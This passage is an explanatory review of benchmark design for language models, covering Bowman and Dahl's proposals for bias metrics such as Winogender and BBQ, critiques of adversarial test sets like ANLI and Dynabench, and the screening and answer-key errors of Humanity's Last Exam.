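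Bowman and Dahl know of no reliable way to remove social bias from the data, and there isn't even an agreed list of biases to remove. They give the example of caste, which Indian names often signal and which managers sometimes use to discriminate in hiring. Indian law and institutions recognise the problem. It also occurs in the United States, where it has no such recognition and where researchers who don't specialise in bias could easily overlook it.

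Any list of biases to test for is also political. American attitudes to race, gender, sexual orientation and disability have changed a lot within living memory, and are still changing. Choosing to test for bias against a group can mean taking that group's side in a current dispute, and may bring researchers into conflict with established institutions.

Bowman and Dahl argue that not testing for a plausible and harmful bias is also a political choice, even if nobody intends it, so benchmark makers can't stay neutral by leaving such tests out. This seems right, since models with that bias can win if the benchmark doesn't test for it. But the argument doesn't settle which biases to test for when time and money are limited. On that question, Bowman and Dahl offer little beyond a rule from a professional code of ethics that gives priority to the needs of less advantaged groups.

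### Separate scores for bias

Bowman and Dahl propose *auxiliary bias metrics*. Experts would build separate test sets, each measuring one specific bias, and anyone who ran the main test would have to run these too. The main test might still reward bias, but the other scores would expose it. Benchmark makers could also add or replace a bias test as norms changed, without rebuilding the benchmark.

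SuperGLUE had already tried this with Winogender, a set of sentences that tests whether changing a pronoun's gender changes which person a model links the pronoun to. Researchers had to run their model on Winogender before they could see any of its other test scores. According to Bowman and Dahl, a large majority of papers reporting SuperGLUE test results left out the Winogender score. One of their examples is the paper on T5, a model that was far more sensitive to irrelevant gender information than people are.

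So compulsory testing did not lead to public reporting. Bowman and Dahl suggest that peer reviewers or conferences could insist on it, or even that the field could introduce professional licences. They also suggest giving researchers only a combined score, so that they can't leave out the bias result. This would stop selective reporting, but it would also hide the bias. If eight language tasks and one bias test counted equally, a model could offset an 8-point drop on the bias test by gaining one point on each task. A combined score also fits badly with Bowman's slides for a talk on the paper, which call for reporting in as much detail as possible because what counts as harmful bias depends on how people use a model.

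### BBQ and its limits

The same slides describe a test that Bowman and his colleagues were building, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). It was meant to cover dozens of documented biases in the United States, and to test bias and accuracy in the same contexts. In one example, a model reads about a grandfather and a grandson and must say who was not comfortable using the phone. The passage doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is "can't be determined". A model that picks the grandfather may be relying on a stereotype about age. Other versions of the passages supply the missing fact, so a model can't get a perfect score by always answering "can't be determined".

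Developers and testers still use BBQ. An evaluation library hosted by the UK government lists a July 2025 result for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which got 76.6% of 3,680 questions right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has a section on BBQ, as do the company's reports for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. This is roughly what Bowman and Dahl wanted, with a developer reporting bias alongside ability. But it is weak evidence that the field has adopted their proposal, because Bowman joined Anthropic after writing the paper. The executive summary of the Fable 5.1 report lists bias among the areas tested but gives no separate result for it.

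BBQ's accuracy score alone is a poor measure of bias. GPT-4o-mini got 23.4% of the questions wrong, but those errors could be stereotyped answers, answers that go against the stereotype, or refusals to name anyone when the passage had made the answer clear. A model whose errors were all stereotyped answers would be much more worrying than one whose errors were all refusals, yet both could score 76.6%. To measure bias, testers have to report how many errors of each kind a model makes. Even then, a good result on biases documented in the United States is little evidence that a model is unbiased about caste in India.

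Bias tests can also fail the validity criterion. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four datasets of contrasting sentences, including Winogender. They found that the datasets' creators often had not clearly explained what they were trying to measure, and that many sentence pairs did not isolate a meaningful stereotype. A better score on these datasets might not mean that a model is less likely to harm anyone. In 2020, Blodgett and others had urged researchers to be precise about which harms they meant and who would suffer them. Bowman and Dahl concede that their own broad proposal doesn't fully do this.

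Most benchmark makers don't seem to have reached the stage where these problems arise. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, reviewed the papers behind 30 popular tests of question answering and reading comprehension. Only one paper reported measures to address how the data represented different social groups, and none gave better representation as a reason for building the benchmark. All but one of the benchmarks were in English only, and just 12 of the papers stated the language.

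Kraft and colleagues also analysed the data of 20 benchmarks by linking the people, places and events in them to entries in Wikidata, a public database. For instance, a question about whether "the Queen" had any siblings leads to the entry for Elizabeth II, which records her gender and country. They found imbalances of gender, religion and geography across a wide range of the benchmarks.

They cite Bowman and Dahl for the idea that biased benchmarks encourage biased models, but they measured something slightly different. Unlike the pronoun example, a test with few questions about women does not necessarily reward a model for stereotyping them. But a model can know much less about women than about men and lose few points on such a test. BBQ would not reveal that weakness either, because its passages contain the answer or leave it open.

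## Why the authors rejected adversarial test sets, and the replies

Bowman and Dahl's own remedies are slow and expensive. A much quicker way to get low scores is to keep only the examples that current models get wrong. They call this *adversarial filtering*, and the model used to select the examples is the *adversary model*.

The term "adversarial test set" covers two different procedures. AFLite, a well-known algorithm, automatically filters a finished dataset, removing the examples that an adversary model classifies easily. In *adversarial data collection*, the method Dynabench uses, people write new examples to fool a model. Researchers had already used this method to build Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a 2020 inference dataset. Writers received a passage and a label, and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each of the first two rounds, the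 researchers trained a stronger model for the writers to fool.

Kiela and colleagues started Dynabench's inference task with ANLI's three rounds, then began a fourth. They estimated that an ANLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.64 for MultiNLI, but argued that adversarial tests could still be good value if they last longer.

### The argument and Dynabench's answers

The Dynabench paper came out in the same month as Bowman and Dahl's, and both teams presented at the same conference. Bowman and Dahl quote Dynabench's website but not the paper, and Kiela and colleagues don't mention Bowman and Dahl. But Kiela and colleagues do answer a list of likely objections, which overlap considerably with Bowman and Dahl's.

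Bowman and Dahl argue that a hard test isn't necessarily a valid one. An inference test full of obscure trivia might stump every model and reveal little about inference. They grant that filtering can remove examples that are easy only because of artifacts, but say it doesn't ensure that the remaining examples test the right skills. In his 2022 keynote, Bowman added that filtering hides the problem, because an adversarial test is sure to be hard for current models and so never looks broken.

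Kiela and colleagues are instead much more interested in worst-case performance than in the average, because people may use these systems in critical settings. That is a good reason to look for failures, but collecting failures doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. Kiela and colleagues also acknowledge a real risk that adversarial examples will be unnatural, and would ideally test models on both adversarial and ordinary data.

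Filtering can also remove whole skills from a test. If the adversary model handles negation perfectly, no example that depends only on negation will get into the test, so a new model that ignores the word "not" will lose no points for it. Kiela and colleagues would therefore keep testing models on all earlier rounds and on any good static test sets, perhaps with less weight on the older ones. This helps, but it needs the static test sets, because earlier rounds cover only skills that some earlier adversary lacked. If the first adversary had mastered negation, only a static test set would check for it.

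Finally, Bowman and Dahl argue that adversarial tests reward models for being different from the adversary, even if they are no better. Suppose the adversary, model A, gets 200 of 1,000 items wrong, and those 200 become the test. Model B also gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong, but its errors are independent of A's. Model C gets only 100 wrong, all of them among A's errors. B would score about 80% on the test and C would score 50%, although C makes half as many errors on the full 1,000 items.

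| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 items | Errors on the 200 test items | Score on the adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adversary) | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| B | 80% | 40 | 80% |
| C | 90% | 100 | 50% |

C makes half as many mistakes as B but scores 30 points lower. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by training a model on text the adversary never saw, so that the model and the adversary would make different mistakes.

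Kiela and colleagues' answer is to use several adversary models with different designs. Whether this works depends on the rule for keeping an item. Suppose the test makers add a second adversary that also gets 200 items wrong, independently of the other models. If they keep only the 40 or so items that both adversaries get wrong, B still scores 80% and C still scores 50%. If they keep every item that at least one adversary gets wrong, they have about 360 items, and C's score rises to 72%. With four such adversaries in total, the test has about 590 items, and C overtakes B, by 83% to 80%. But the test then contains more than half of the original items, so it is much closer to an ordinary test. Humanity's First Exam used the more lenient rule, with five models.

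Adding more adversaries can't solve the problem of models that don't exist yet. Kiela and colleagues call this "a very valid criticism". They assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable stand-in for future ones, but admit that this isn't guaranteed.

### Filtering with 18 adversaries

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen et al., 2021), Bowman and three colleagues tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They used AFLite to filter two inference datasets and two sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, repeating the process with each of 18 adversary models.

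AFLite uses the adversary to turn each example into a list of numbers. It then trains many weak classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the examples that enough of them label correctly, and repeats until there are few left to remove. Phang and colleagues filtered only the evaluation examples and tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the examples that remained.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set. After the set was filtered with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would get about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, most of all on the inference datasets. On the commonsense questions, stronger models still tended to score higher.

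Unstable rankings don't prove that the filter is unfair. As Phang and colleagues point out, if most of the remaining examples are too hard for every model, the models are mostly guessing and their order depends on luck. The scores on the inference datasets are all between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

But luck doesn't explain the results when the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model. No tested model rose in rank, and all but the weakest fell by several places, whereas luck alone would have moved some up.

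The filter also favoured examples that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each inference example, and they agreed less on the examples that survived stronger adversaries. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

The evidence on adversarial data collection was more limited, because only two of the 18 models had been used as adversaries to build existing datasets. One of them, RoBERTa-Large, scored well below chance on the ANLI rounds that people had written to fool it, while most other models scored at about chance.

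Phang and colleagues cautiously concluded that adversarial construction could still be a viable way to make harder benchmarks. They advised researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the adversary's score.

### "Unfixably broken"

Bowman went much further in his July 2022 keynote at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)*, where he called the method "unfixably broken" as a way of creating benchmark test sets. He still considered it promising for collecting training data and for studying how models fail.

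The experiments with Phang support a weaker claim. The choice of adversary can distort rankings, especially for models related to the adversary, but the strongest models still did relatively well on ANLI. Bowman's argument about absolute scores doesn't depend on those experiments. A model will score 0% on a test made up of its own errors, however few it makes.

The same is true of people. In the earlier example of ambiguous labels, a careful reader disagreed with the majority on 8% of a benchmark's items. On a test containing only those items, that reader would score 0% despite understanding the text.

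Dynabench has other people check each example, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an example is kept if three checkers agree on its label or, failing that, if four out of five do. If people split 60/40 on an example's label, it would still have about a 48% chance of being kept.

Bowman had already warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers who treat adversarial scores as measures of ability understate what current systems can do, and risk losing credibility when they warn about real harms. Kiela and colleagues come close to this mistake when they cite GPT-3's near-random score on ANLI as evidence that models were still far from human performance. GPT-3 was not one of the models ANLI was built to fool, so its score was not low by definition. But a test built from other language models' failures can't show how far GPT-3 was from people on inference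 in general.

### Adversarial examples as training data

Bowman and Dahl also worried that adversarial filtering makes datasets less diverse. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues cited this worry and tested it on training data. Over 20 rounds, crowdworkers wrote inference examples about ten passages. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Wallace and colleagues then trained models on each group's examples and tested them on about 980 examples that experts had written without a model.

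Training on the third group's examples led to 26% fewer errors than training on the first group's, although the ordinary examples worked best for the first four rounds. The third group's data was also more varied, with about 25,600 distinct word pairs against 23,300, and had fewer artifacts. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data. Examples written to fool the fixed model, however, were slightly more alike than the ordinary ones.

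So adversarial writing doesn't have to reduce diversity, at least if the model keeps changing. But this result concerns training data, and Wallace and colleagues needed a non-adversarial test to measure it. The benefit also didn't extend to HANS or to the MultiNLI examples from unfamiliar sources. In a 2021 study of question answering, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues ran a single adversarial round and found that the resulting training data helped only on adversarial tests.

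There may also be a limit to what repeated rounds can achieve. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), who credit Bowman and Dahl's paper as their inspiration, studied an idealised version of the process in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In each round, annotators find every kind of example the current model gets wrong and add them to the data. Developers then train a new model whose error rate on the updated data is at most a small number ε.

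If the starting data is similar enough to the examples that matter, a majority vote of the first three models has an error rate on the order of ε². For an ε of 5%, that is 0.25%, ignoring constant factors. Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds need not improve on this, because new models can get wrong what earlier ones got right. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't conflict with the steady gains that Wallace and colleagues saw over many rounds. Mislabelled examples also accumulate in the benchmark, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail on it.

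### What Bowman and Potts agreed on

Potts, a co-author of the Dynabench paper, defended adversarial testing when he interviewed Bowman in 2023. He argued that once a company releases a system, the public will quickly find its weaknesses, so its developers should look for them first. Bowman agreed, and objected only to publishing the resulting examples as a fixed benchmark for other people's models. He told Potts that his many public arguments with Douwe Kiela, who led Dynabench, were essentially about the decision to give test-set scores such prominence on the platform.

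Bowman would have preferred to highlight another Dynabench measure, the *validated model error rate*. This is the number of model errors that other people confirm, divided by the total number of examples that people write. Potts thought it would be better to have ten models in the loop than one, and concluded that he and Bowman were "fundamentally in agreement".

The validated model error rate avoids the ranking problem because people write new examples for each model. If they drew examples at random from the 1,000 items in the table, models A and B would fail on 20% of them and C on 10%, which ranks them correctly. But the writers look for weaknesses, so a fair comparison requires equally skilled people to put the same effort into fooling each model.

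Bowman and Dahl had themselves suggested something similar in 2021. Organisers would hold occasional adversarial competitions to compare systems by how hard it is to find valid examples they get wrong. Researchers would still use an ordinary benchmark for routine testing.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmark makers have continued to screen questions against models. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts, offering a $500,000 prize pool. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached expert reviewers, who helped choose the final set.

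At launch GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

This kind of screening also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If a question's key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question gets through. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and 2% had wrong keys. If no model happened to match a wrong key, all 1,400 of those questions would have got through, or about 11% of the 13,000. QuALITY had careful readers to catch such mistakes, but here that was up to the reviewers.

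They missed many. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the physics questions, in which 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. The researchers also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard.

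Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the unsettled questions needed expertise that the auditors lacked, so more than 668 may have had correct answers. The errors were common enough to affect scores. Eight leading models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as part of their evidence, which could have favoured corrections that models agree with, although experts made the final decisions.

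Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but progress was slower. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that all reported scores were still below 30% in June 2025. A March 2026 article, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives 25.3% for GPT-5 and 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, then the leader. Those figures predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026, which have probably scored higher.

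The newer models outscored the older ones, so the benchmark still showed large improvements despite the screening. This counts against the broadest version of Bowman's claim. Smaller differences are harder to trust, since correcting the questions raised scores by more than half the 13-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The absolute scores also depend heavily on which questions testers keep. *FUSE* (2026), a study of methods for choosing among a model's answers, used 649 of the questions and left out any with no correct responses. On that subset, the average accuracy of a single response was 52.1%.
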